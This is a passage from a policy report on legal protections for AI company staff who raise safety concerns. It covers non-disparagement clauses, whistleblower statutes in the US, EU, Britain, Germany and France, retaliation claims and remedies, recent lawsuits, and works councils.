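Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong in July 2024. He also acknowledged that some of these agreements had not made clear whether the employee could mention the clause. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened to cancel vested equity.

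The clause became the subject of a dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises reporting by *The Washington Post*, reports that many employees in London had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes the clause as lifelong and reports that Google will ease the terms for new staff. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google has already changed new contracts and says it does not apply the restriction to former employees.

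If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against former staff, it would lose little by releasing them in writing, as OpenAI did. A statement to the press might help a former employee in court, but few people would want to depend on it. One DeepMind employee told the *Post* that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

In March 2025 Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who had just published a highly critical memoir. Meta relied on her 2017 severance agreement, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The publisher had not signed the agreement and continued to sell the book. Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. The memoir was not mainly about AI, but the case shows how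 quickly a company can get such an order through private arbitration, without going to court.

xAI's exit contracts do not appear to be public. In March 2024 the news site TechCrunch described internal documents from SpaceX, now xAI's parent company. They let SpaceX bar current and former employees from share sales for breaking written company policies or for "an act of dishonesty against the company". A term like that never mentions criticism, but the company decides when someone has broken a policy.

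### Limits under US law

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The SEC can act on the wording of an agreement alone. It fined KBR over a confidentiality statement without finding that the statement had stopped anyone from reporting. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements with its clients. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

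The SEC rule applies only to agreements that could keep people from reporting to the SEC, and a company can usually comply by adding an exception for those reports without changing the rest of the agreement. Whistleblower Network News describes restrictive NDAs as securities violations in themselves, which is too broad.

A company can sue an employee for disclosing a trade secret even if there is no NDA. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An evaluator can therefore show confidential test results to their own lawyer to ask whether a launch broke the law. Contracts that protect confidential information are supposed to mention this immunity. If an employer leaves it out, it cannot recover legal fees or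 punitive damages from that employee under the Act.

The immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so it probably would not cover a report of the explosives finding. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside researchers, or foreign authorities such as the EU's AI Office.

Section 1107.1 of SB 53, in FindLaw's copy, forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the section protects. It separately forbids contracts that block reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, through permanent workplace notices or in writing at least once a year. The notice requirement could matter as much as the ban, because it informs employees who would otherwise know only what their contract says.

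SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general even if nobody has broken the law, but the immunity in federal trade-secret law requires a suspected violation. A company that sued over a report without one would probably be retaliating illegally under SB 53, but a cautious lawyer would still look for a possible violation to include. SB 53 also does not mention former employees, so someone who signs an exit agreement after their last day may have a weaker claim to its protection.

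California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, has a broader rule on exit agreements. An agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state that the employee may still discuss workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful, such as harassment or discrimination. The employer must tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally include five business days, so the deadline alone may have been legal. The Act also bars employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on a clause that hides unlawful acts.

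Federal labour law also limits confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses for employees who are not supervisors or managers. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 workers severance agreements with broad versions of both. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering the agreements was illegal, because workers who signed would give up their right to act together over working conditions. A federal appeals court enforced the board's order against the hospital in September 2024 but did not endorse all of its reasoning.

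In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The board does not appear to have overruled the ruling itself, but President Trump's appointees could, and a company has less reason to fear a case now than in 2023. Even if the ruling stands, it would give a safety researcher limited help, because warning the public about a model's effect on strangers may not concern working conditions in the way that telling former colleagues about the terms of a severance offer does.

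### The EU and Britain

In Munich, the evaluator could largely ignore the contract when making a report that the Whistleblower Directive protects. No agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights the directive gives. Whistleblowers are also not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection applies to trade secrets too and, unlike the American immunity, can cover a disclosure to the press if the conditions for going public are met.

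In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 has a similar effect. It voids any part of an agreement between a worker and their employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. The Google DeepMind clause therefore could not stop an employee in London from telling a manager about a danger to safety, or from telling a regulator or journalist when the stricter conditions for those disclosures are met. But section 43J covers agreements with the employer, and a US parent company often grants the shares, so a company could argue that a forfeiture clause in the share agreement falls outside the section.

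Two later British reforms deal with other subjects and do not help someone who wants to criticise a company's approach to AI safety. Since October 2025, NDAs cannot prevent victims of crime from speaking to the police, lawyers and certain others. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also contains a rule against clauses that silence workers about harassment or discrimination, but the rule needs regulations to bring it into force.

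### What a company can still forbid

| Rule | Speech that a contract cannot block | Speech that it may still block |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Reports to the SEC about possible securities violations | Reports on other subjects, and public criticism |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | The Act gives immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to US officials or a lawyer, but does not void contracts | Disclosure of secrets about a lawful danger, or to the press or outside researchers |
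| SB 53 | Covered employees' reports of catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53 to the permitted recipients | Public statements, and reports of lesser dangers that break no law |
| California's severance rules | Discussion of conduct at work that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful | Criticism of lawful conduct |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Non-supervisory employees' discussion of working conditions | Criticism unrelated to working conditions |
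| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports and public disclosures that meet its conditions | Criticism that reports no breach |
| Britain's section 43J | Protected disclosures, including of dangers that break no law | Opinions, and disclosures that fail the test for their recipient |

Criticism that reports no breach has the least protection. Jacob Coxon's posts about OpenAI and Anthropic revealed no secrets and accused neither company of breaking a law. If a former employee with a lifelong non-disparagement clause wrote the same words, none of the rules in the table would clearly protect that person. British law would help only if the statement contained information about a danger, and a general judgement about a race to superintelligence might not contain any.

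An American court could refuse to enforce the clause on public policy grounds. LawAI notes that courts sometimes do this for whistleblowers, but that an NDA can deter people even when a court might not enforce it.

Confidentiality rules can also lead to an employee's dismissal without any special exit agreement. OpenAI relied on its policies for handling sensitive information when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, the company had an ordinary security reason to restrict it.

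The three researchers say they stayed within their job mandates. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators more access when it dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with such a group. Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

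Bullock is probably right about the law, and a general right to share secrets with any nonprofit would be hard to defend. But an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators needs to know which information they may share. A broad NDA does not specify this, and the company can decide afterwards that a conversation went too far. Developers could avoid much of the problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what staff may disclose, and giving staff a copy.

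### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

Nobody appears to have measured how NDAs affect safety dissent at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, PNAS, 2026), which studies state laws that stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed such laws, beginning in 2019. The paper uses millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, to examine what changed after the laws and whether it changed more in industries where NDAs are common.

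The average rating fell by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). For an employer rated 3.5 out of five, that is roughly a fifth of a star. Most of the fall was at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the section on an employer's faults grew about 8% longer, while the section on its good points stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details of their identity. A 2022 version of the study, by Sockin and colleagues, also reported a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies, which are closer to whistleblowing than online reviews are.

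These results suggest that NDAs had been keeping real information from the public. But they do not isolate the effect of the contracts, because the laws Sockin and colleagues studied also strengthened protection against retaliation. It is also uncertain whether the results apply to AI companies. A person describing harassment on Glassdoor can stay anonymous among thousands of employees, but a person who discloses the result of a particular safety test could be easier to identify, because only a handful of people may know it.

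*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the press published more news about the affected companies, and the articles became more negative. The increase was greatest for large, well-known companies, and the leading AI developers fit that description. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, so investors seem to have learned something from them. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after similar laws. This finding concerns worker safety rather than product safety, but it suggests that companies fix some problems once staff can talk about them.

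The laws may also have drawbacks. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found that laws weakening NDAs reduced the hiring of women at male-dominated start-ups, apparently because the companies saw a greater legal risk. The affected start-ups also raised less venture capital, though they promoted more women. An AI developer might similarly be less willing to hire outspoken safety researchers if it could no longer restrict what they said.

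The fear that limiting secret settlements would increase litigation has less support. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes research on more than 250,000 case filings from before and after California's STAND Act, which limits such settlements. The researchers found no sharp change in the number of cases and no sign that cases took significantly longer. The Act still lets the parties keep the settlement amount secret, so companies could continue to settle without disclosing what they had paid.

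### Published policies on raising concerns

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In the policy, OpenAI describes internal reporting channels, including a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and promises not to retaliate against staff who report in good faith. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

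In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, job candidates or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would allow them to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. This promise goes further than the American statutes because it covers public criticism and applies even if no law has been broken.

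It is less clear whether an employee could enforce these promises. Employers often state that their policies create no contractual rights and can be changed at any time, which would weaken an implied-contract claim in California. An employee would have a stronger case if the promise appeared in their own contract or in a signed release. OpenAI's 2024 letter to former staff is probably more useful to them than its general policy, because in the letter OpenAI told each person that it would not cancel their units.

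Courts elsewhere may give a policy more weight. A German employer that makes a clear promise to its whole workforce can be contractually bound by it. British employers usually describe their policies as non-contractual, but a tribunal can still consider whether the employer broke them when deciding if a dismissal was fair.

In the letter that Constantin describes, House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A public promise would put some pressure on OpenAI, but staff could enforce it in court only if the company wrote it into their contracts and said which outside organisations it covered.

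## Proving retaliation and what a successful claim brings

Suppose the evaluator in San Francisco had found that the model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, which SB 53 allows them to report. Six weeks after they told a manager, the company dismissed them for mishandling confidential files. To win a retaliation claim, the evaluator has to connect the dismissal to the report. How hard that is depends on how strong the connection must be and who has to prove it.

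### The contributing-factor test

SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets a two-step test. The evaluator must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning it played some part, even if other reasons mattered more. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a higher standard, roughly meaning highly probable. The same test applies to claims under section 1102.5, and Grassley's federal bill would use it too.

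Sarbanes-Oxley also uses this test. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports that were supposed to be independent, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. In his case under the Act, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. An AI company could therefore lose even if the manager sincerely thought that the evaluator's persistence made them a poor colleague. But in 2025 an appeals court threw out Murray's award of about $900,000 because the trial judge had described a contributing factor too loosely, and Murray faced a new trial.

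The second step can defeat an employee who has already proved retaliation. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a sheriff's deputy reported a confrontation with a retired deputy. He said that the retired man's friends then had him suspended, his home searched and his medical benefits stopped. The jury found that his report had contributed to the department's actions, but that the department would have done the same without it. He received no damages, and the appeal court refused to make the county pay his legal fees (Borkenheim, 2025, *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*).

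Borkenheim, whose firm represents employers, encourages them to document their reasons for any action that an employee might call retaliation. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) advises companies to consider consulting lawyers before they cut off the access of someone who has raised a legal concern. This advice is sensible for an honest employer, but it also means that an evaluator should expect the employer to have well-documented reasons. The best rebuttal is usually evidence of how the employer treated colleagues who did similar things. If Leopold Aschenbrenner could prove that colleagues had shared similar documents with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would find it hard to show that it would have dismissed him just for sharing his.

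California also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. Our evaluator lost their job after six weeks, within that period. However, the presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which refers to the chapter containing section 1102.5 and not to SB 53's separate chapter, so it may not apply to a report of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

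Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a 90-day presumption of retaliation to the federal bill. An evaluator who reports problems every week would always be within 90 days of a report, and employers could object to this. But an employer with a good reason for a dismissal can still rebut the presumption, and a company that wants to remove a critic can wait until the 90 days have passed.

### The burden of proof in the EU and Britain

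Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the evaluator in Munich has less to prove. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its action. Germany also requires the employee to allege that the harm resulted from the report.

The presumption changes little for an ordinary dismissal in Munich, because the employer already has to justify the dismissal. It helps most where German dismissal law gives no protection, such as in an office of eight people or during an employee's first six months. It also covers other kinds of harm, such as a transfer away from unreleased models or the company's refusal to renew a fixed-term contract.

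British law is harder on whistleblowers. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for it, so a disclosure that only contributed is not enough. If the employee has worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, the employer has to show its reason for the dismissal. Otherwise, the employee has to prove that the disclosure was the principal reason.

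Tribunals may also separate what an employee disclosed from how they behaved while disclosing it. In *Kong v. Gulf International Bank* (2022), a senior auditor had told the bank's head of legal that a standard agreement left the bank exposed. The lawyer felt the auditor had attacked her competence, and the bank dismissed the auditor. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the principal reason for the dismissal was the auditor's conduct towards a colleague, not the disclosure. A London employer could make a similar argument about how a researcher like Tomek Korbak communicated with METR.

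Kong still won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. Such claims will be worth more to highly paid researchers once the cap on compensation ends in January 2027.

British law is more generous to workers who suffer harm short of dismissal. The employer has to show that the disclosure did not materially influence its actions. If a manager excludes an evaluator from testing because of a disclosure, the evaluator may therefore have an easier case to prove than if the company had dismissed them.

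### Orders before trial

A court may take years to decide whether a dismissal was lawful. In the meantime, SB 53 allows a covered employee to ask for a temporary injunction, which could require the company to reinstate them. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction.

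An injunction may be the most valuable remedy in SB 53, because an evaluator who stays employed keeps drawing a salary, earning shares and, if they need one, holding a work visa. But it cannot prevent the company from disciplining an employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, and the company will say that mishandling files was unrelated. The company could also put the evaluator on paid leave, which would preserve their income but not their access to test results. LawAI notes that employees who report breaches of SB 53 under the general statute can also seek an injunction. Grassley's bill does not provide for one.

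A dismissed whistleblower in Britain can ask for interim relief, but only within seven days of the dismissal. To grant it, the tribunal must think the claim is likely to succeed, which judges treat as a considerably higher standard than an even chance. If the employer refuses to take the employee back, the tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the full hearing. In Germany, an employee who wins at first instance can usually insist on returning to work during the appeal.

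### Compensation, shares and penalties

The table gives the usual deadline for a claim and what an employee can recover. The entry for the federal bill follows Gitau and colleagues.

| Law | Time to start a claim | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Probably three years | Damages, the job back, lawyers' fees |
| New York, section 740 | Two years | The job back, lost pay, lawyers' fees, and sometimes punitive damages |
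| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | The job back, lost pay with interest, other losses |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Six years, or three from discovering the key facts, up to ten in all | The job back, double lost pay with interest, other losses |
| Germany | Three weeks to challenge a dismissal | The job continues, with damages for financial loss |
| Britain | Three months, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends to six once that change is in force | Uncapped compensation, rarely the job back |

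British awards can be very large. In *Timis v. Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal held two directors of an oil company personally liable, together with the company, for about £1.7 million after they had its chief executive dismissed for whistleblowing. Germany's whistleblower statute has no award for distress comparable to Britain's, so employees there still depend mostly on negotiated settlements.

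For AI staff, the size of an award depends heavily on whether "back pay" includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for an engineer at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and the engineer spends a year out of work, double back pay on the cash alone comes to about $557,000. The doubling, which is supposed to deter employers, would then only replace the lost equity. With equity included, the same award would be about $1.1 million.

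An employee can probably recover vested equity if the company takes it away, but recovering unvested equity is less certain. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options but have also called such losses speculative, because nobody knows how long the employee would have stayed or what the shares would have been worth. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The ruling doesn't prevent employees from claiming them as another kind of loss, but it gives employers an argument against counting them as back pay. Gitau and colleagues would settle the matter by naming equity in the bill, which Congress could do in a few words.

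The penalties are small. California can impose up to $10,000, paid to the employee, for each violation of its whistleblower protections. LawAI doubts that this would deter a large frontier developer. Even a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for that category takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be up to $5 million for a company at that threshold. They also propose criminal liability for managers who knowingly retaliate.

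LawAI accepts that a lawsuit may deter a company even if the fine does not. A public-policy claim can add punitive damages, and a trial can make internal documents public. Separately from any retaliation claim, the SEC pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it recovers when the sanctions exceed $1 million. According to Debevoise, these awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, so few AI employees should count on one.

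### Arbitration, cost and visas

Many American employment contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. There is no jury, the hearing is usually confidential, and the loser can rarely appeal. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that employees won 21% of the arbitrations that reached an award, and the median award to those who won was $36,500. Earlier studies of employment trials found higher win rates and larger awards, though the comparison is imperfect because the employees and claims that go to arbitration differ from those that go to trial. Secrecy is itself a serious drawback in a safety case, since other staff and regulators may never hear the evidence.

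SB 53 does not exempt retaliation claims from arbitration, and California could not easily add an exemption, because federal law generally overrides state rules that single out arbitration clauses. Congress can make exceptions. It has barred employers from using a contract signed in advance to force Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims into arbitration, and a 2022 law lets employees avoid arbitration in cases of sexual harassment or assault. In November 2026 a federal appeals court relied on the 2022 law when it refused to send a harassment suit by eight former SpaceX employees to arbitration, according to *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration* (McKay, 2026). The court held that the employees did not first have to prove that their harassment claims would survive a motion to dismiss.

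A safety researcher with no harassment or securities claim has no such exception from arbitration. Grassley's bill would create one, so it may help even Californians whom SB 53 already protects. An employee bound by an arbitration clause can still complain to California's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year. The commissioner is not a party to the clause and can investigate despite it.

Cost is less of a barrier in California than in most American litigation, because the court can order the company to pay a successful employee's lawyers, and an employee who loses does not normally pay the company's. But the *Lampkin* ruling increases the risk for a lawyer who takes a case for a share of the winnings, since the lawyer can prove retaliation and still earn nothing. In Britain each side usually pays its own costs at a tribunal, so legal fees can consume much of a modest award. Gitau and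 colleagues mention that the AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants and access to lawyers, many of whom work without charge.

US rules usually give employees on work visas 60 days to stay after a job ends, far less time than any lawsuit takes. They can continue a case from abroad, but Ganz and Koch point out that losing the visa may make it difficult to file a claim and pursue it in court. Reinstatement would also require the employer to sponsor the employee again. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the government grant work authorisation for up to two years, renewable during the case, to people who can document both a disclosure and what the employer did afterwards. Someone could abuse such a rule to extend a stay, although requiring documents would screen out the most obvious cases.

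### The suits against Figure AI and xAI

Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, fired its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in federal court on 21 November, alleging that the company had disregarded several of his concerns in its hurry to bring a robot to market. Figure's latest funding round had valued it at $39 billion (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

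DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) summarises the complaint. Gruendel alleges that impact tests showed one model could strike with far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He says a robot struck a refrigerator, leaving a deep dent, and narrowly missed an employee. He also alleges that the company had no formal system for recording such incidents and that someone removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval. Gruendel put his concerns to senior leaders in writing and lost his job a few days after his most detailed warnings. He says the company gave a "change in direction" as the reason.

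A Figure spokesperson has since said that the company dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. The claims had not been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Gruendel is suing under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and for dismissal in violation of public policy. He seeks lost pay, damages for harm to his career, penalties, punitive damages and lawyers' fees. If his dates are right, he can use the 90-day presumption. He also has an easier legal argument than most AI evaluators, because a robot that can injure nearby staff is an ordinary workplace safety issue. Figure's two explanations, a change of direction and poor performance, can both be true. But to meet the clear-and-convincing standard, Figure will probably need records of poor performance from before his warnings.

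Devin Kim's suit against xAI and its parent SpaceX is closer to the evaluator's situation. Kim filed it in a California state court on 9 June 2026, about nine months after his dismissal, and claims retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced him as its new president. His new salary will reduce any claim for lost pay, so shares could make up much of what he stands to recover. SpaceX has since gone public, so any lost shares now have a market price, but a court would still have to decide how many he would have earned.

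### How often claims succeed

Few whistleblowers win a formal decision. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Employees won 3.6% of the complaints that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5% of the cases that went on to the department's judges. Many lost on legal grounds, such as missing the deadline, which was then only 90 days, or working for an employer the Act did not cover. Their cases ended before anyone examined why the employer had acted, so the favourable burden of proof did not help them.

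These figures are old, and Congress has since lengthened the deadline and widened the Act's coverage. The department's later annual figures still show few findings in favour of employees and many more settlements. In Britain, under 5% of whistleblowing claims typically succeed at a tribunal hearing, according to Ministry of Justice statistics, but most claimants settle or withdraw before a hearing.

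These percentages are not a reliable estimate of an AI company employee's chance of winning. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims, often on confidential terms, so the cases that reach a decision are probably weaker than average. A settlement may be a good result for the employee or a small payment to end a weak case, and the statistics don't distinguish between the two. They also leave out employees who decided not to sue. Nobody appears to publish separate figures for AI companies, and SB 53 is too new to have produced a useful record of decisions.

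## Works councils, unions and collective protest

An employee who brings a retaliation claim usually faces the company alone. Employees who object together are harder to dismiss, and in some countries they can elect representatives who have legal rights of their own. Most of these rights exist to protect staff from their employer, so they would help an evaluator facing retaliation more than members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm.

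### Forming a German works council

A German workplace has a works council only if its employees elect one. The workplace must have at least five permanent employees who can vote, three of whom can stand for election, according to Gesetze im Internet's *Works Constitution Act* (2001). Three employees, or a union with a member at the workplace, can call a meeting to appoint an election board. The employer pays for the election and cannot veto it. Council members serve four years and need not belong to a union, according to Germany Trade & Invest's *Employee Representation*. The latest regular elections were due in 2026, according to IG Metall's *How do I set up a works council?*, but a workplace without a council can hold its first election at any time.

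The eight-person Munich office that is exempt from ordinary dismissal protection could therefore still have a one-member works council, but it probably wouldn't. In its surveys, Germany's Institute for Employment Research finds councils in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, mostly the larger ones.

The table lists the council's main powers. Senior executives fall outside the Act, so the council does not represent them.

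| Section of the Act | Subject | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Laws, safety rules and agreements that benefit employees | The information the council needs to check compliance |
| 87 | Listed subjects, including conduct at work, technology that can monitor staff, and health and safety at work | Agreement with the council, or a decision by a conciliation committee |
| 99 | Hiring and transfers, in companies with more than 20 voters | The council's consent, which it may refuse only on listed grounds |
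| 102 | Dismissals | A hearing before each one |
| 106 | The company's economic affairs, if it has more than 100 permanent employees | Information for a finance committee |

### How a council could help the evaluator

Before dismissing the evaluator, the Munich managers would have to give the council their reasons. The council then has a week to object, or three days if the dismissal is without notice, according to Haufe's *Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, § 102 Mitbestimmung bei Kündigungen*. A dismissal without this hearing is void. The rule applies even in very small offices and during an employee's first six months, when the employer would not otherwise have to justify its decision.

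The works council cannot stop the dismissal, but the hearing makes it harder for the employer to use a pretext. In court, the employer generally cannot rely on a reason that it knew at the time but withheld from the council. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details when it dismissed him. Had he worked in Munich, a works council would have been entitled to those details before the dismissal.

If the council objects to an ordinary dismissal on certain grounds, such as another suitable vacancy at the company, and the employee sues, the company must normally keep the employee at work until the case ends. Retaliation is not one of those grounds, so a council that thinks the company is punishing a critic would have to object on one that is.

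The council's right to consent to transfers may matter more. A manager can often move the evaluator from testing unreleased models to writing documentation under the contract, but in a large enough company the move would also need the council's consent. The council can refuse if the transfer harms the employee without good reason. The company then has to ask a labour court to overrule the refusal.

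Council members have even stronger protection. The employer cannot dismiss them with notice while they are in office or for a year afterwards, unless it closes the workplace or their department. It needs the consent of the council or a court to dismiss a serving member for gross misconduct. A safety researcher on the council is therefore much harder to dismiss than a colleague with the same opinions who is not a member.

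In return, members may not reveal business secrets that they learned through their office and that the employer has expressly marked as confidential. Revealing them can be a crime. A council that received the explosives finding this way could discuss it internally and with employee representatives on the supervisory board, but could not publish it. A member who had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act could still report it to an authority under Germany's whistleblower statute, which overrides many confidentiality duties.

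### The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling

The council's strongest power is its right to withhold consent under section 87. German courts interpret the section's monitoring provision broadly. An employer needs the council's consent for any technology capable of monitoring staff, even if it does not intend to use it that way, and courts have applied this requirement to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company Facebook page (Ius Laboris). The industry association Bitkom (2023) asked parliament to limit this requirement to cases where the employer actually uses the data for monitoring.

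On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court applied section 87 to generative AI. A medical technology manufacturer had let its staff use ChatGPT for work through private accounts, at their own expense, and had posted guidelines on its intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the works council asked for an injunction to ban the tool and to stop the employer from posting the guidelines.

The court ruled against the council, treating the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's consent. According to Bird & Bird, the court also saw no risk of surveillance, because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. OpenAI might record what an employee typed, but the employer could not see it. The court also rejected the council's argument about health. This was a first-instance ruling on an urgent application, so other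 courts may disagree.

The result depended on the staff using private accounts. An AI developer would normally give its staff company accounts for its own models and log what they did, so a works council in Munich could insist on agreeing terms before staff used them. The council could bring in an expert at the company's expense, because since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs one to assess AI at work. This would give employees some say over internal use, which is the use regulators know least about. But if the two sides could not agree, the conciliation committee would decide only how to protect staff from monitoring, and would have no mandate to decide whether the model was dangerous in other ways, such as whether it might help someone build a bomb.

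Consent rights over monitoring also protect dissent more directly. A company would need the council's agreement to install software that scans staff messages for leaks. In a 2008 case about the American company Honeywell, the Federal Labour Court held that a council also has a say in how employees must report misconduct. A council could therefore negotiate for a reporting channel that people trust.

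### Whether any of these rights covers a model's safety

In Germany's Works Constitution Act, safety means the safety of people at work. If Figure AI had built its robots in Munich, a works council could have demanded action on Robert Gruendel's warnings, because the robots worked near staff. A council could also negotiate limits on how long evaluators spend reading disturbing outputs. But its consent right and its general right to information don't cover a model that endangers only customers and strangers.

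The finance committee comes closest, because the company must tell it about production plans and any other project that could materially affect employees' interests. A launch that might lead to lawsuits or a large fine arguably qualifies. But the company can withhold information that would endanger its business secrets, and the committee can only discuss what it is told. The Act also exempts organisations that mainly serve scientific purposes from having a finance committee. A commercial developer would struggle to qualify, though one whose German office did only research might claim the exemption.

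If 5% of the workforce supports a proposed topic, such as a model's safety, the works council must put it on its agenda within two months. The council could then raise the issue with management, but management would be free to ignore it.

### The French alert right

French law also covers dangers to people outside the company. Since 2013, the Labour Code has required workers to alert their employer immediately if they believe in good faith that its products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment. The worker puts the alert in writing, and the employer must reply and state what it intends to do. The worker does not need to identify a breach of the law.

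Staff representatives on a company's social and economic committee can raise the same alert. French companies must hold elections for this committee once they have had at least 11 employees for a year. The employer must examine the problem with the representative who raised it. If they disagree, or the employer does nothing for a month, the worker or the representative can take the matter to the prefect, who represents the central government locally.

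A researcher at Mistral could try this with a dangerous model, but nobody appears to have tested it in court. The law followed scandals over asbestos and the drug Mediator, and its wording suits factories better than software. A finding that a model has expert-level ability with pathogens would fit "public health" fairly well. The explosives finding would be harder to fit, because the company could call a bombing a matter of public security. A prefect would also have little idea how to assess either finding.

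French committees also have a right to be consulted about new technology at work. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee. As in Germany, the issue was the tools' effect on staff.

### Seats on the supervisory board

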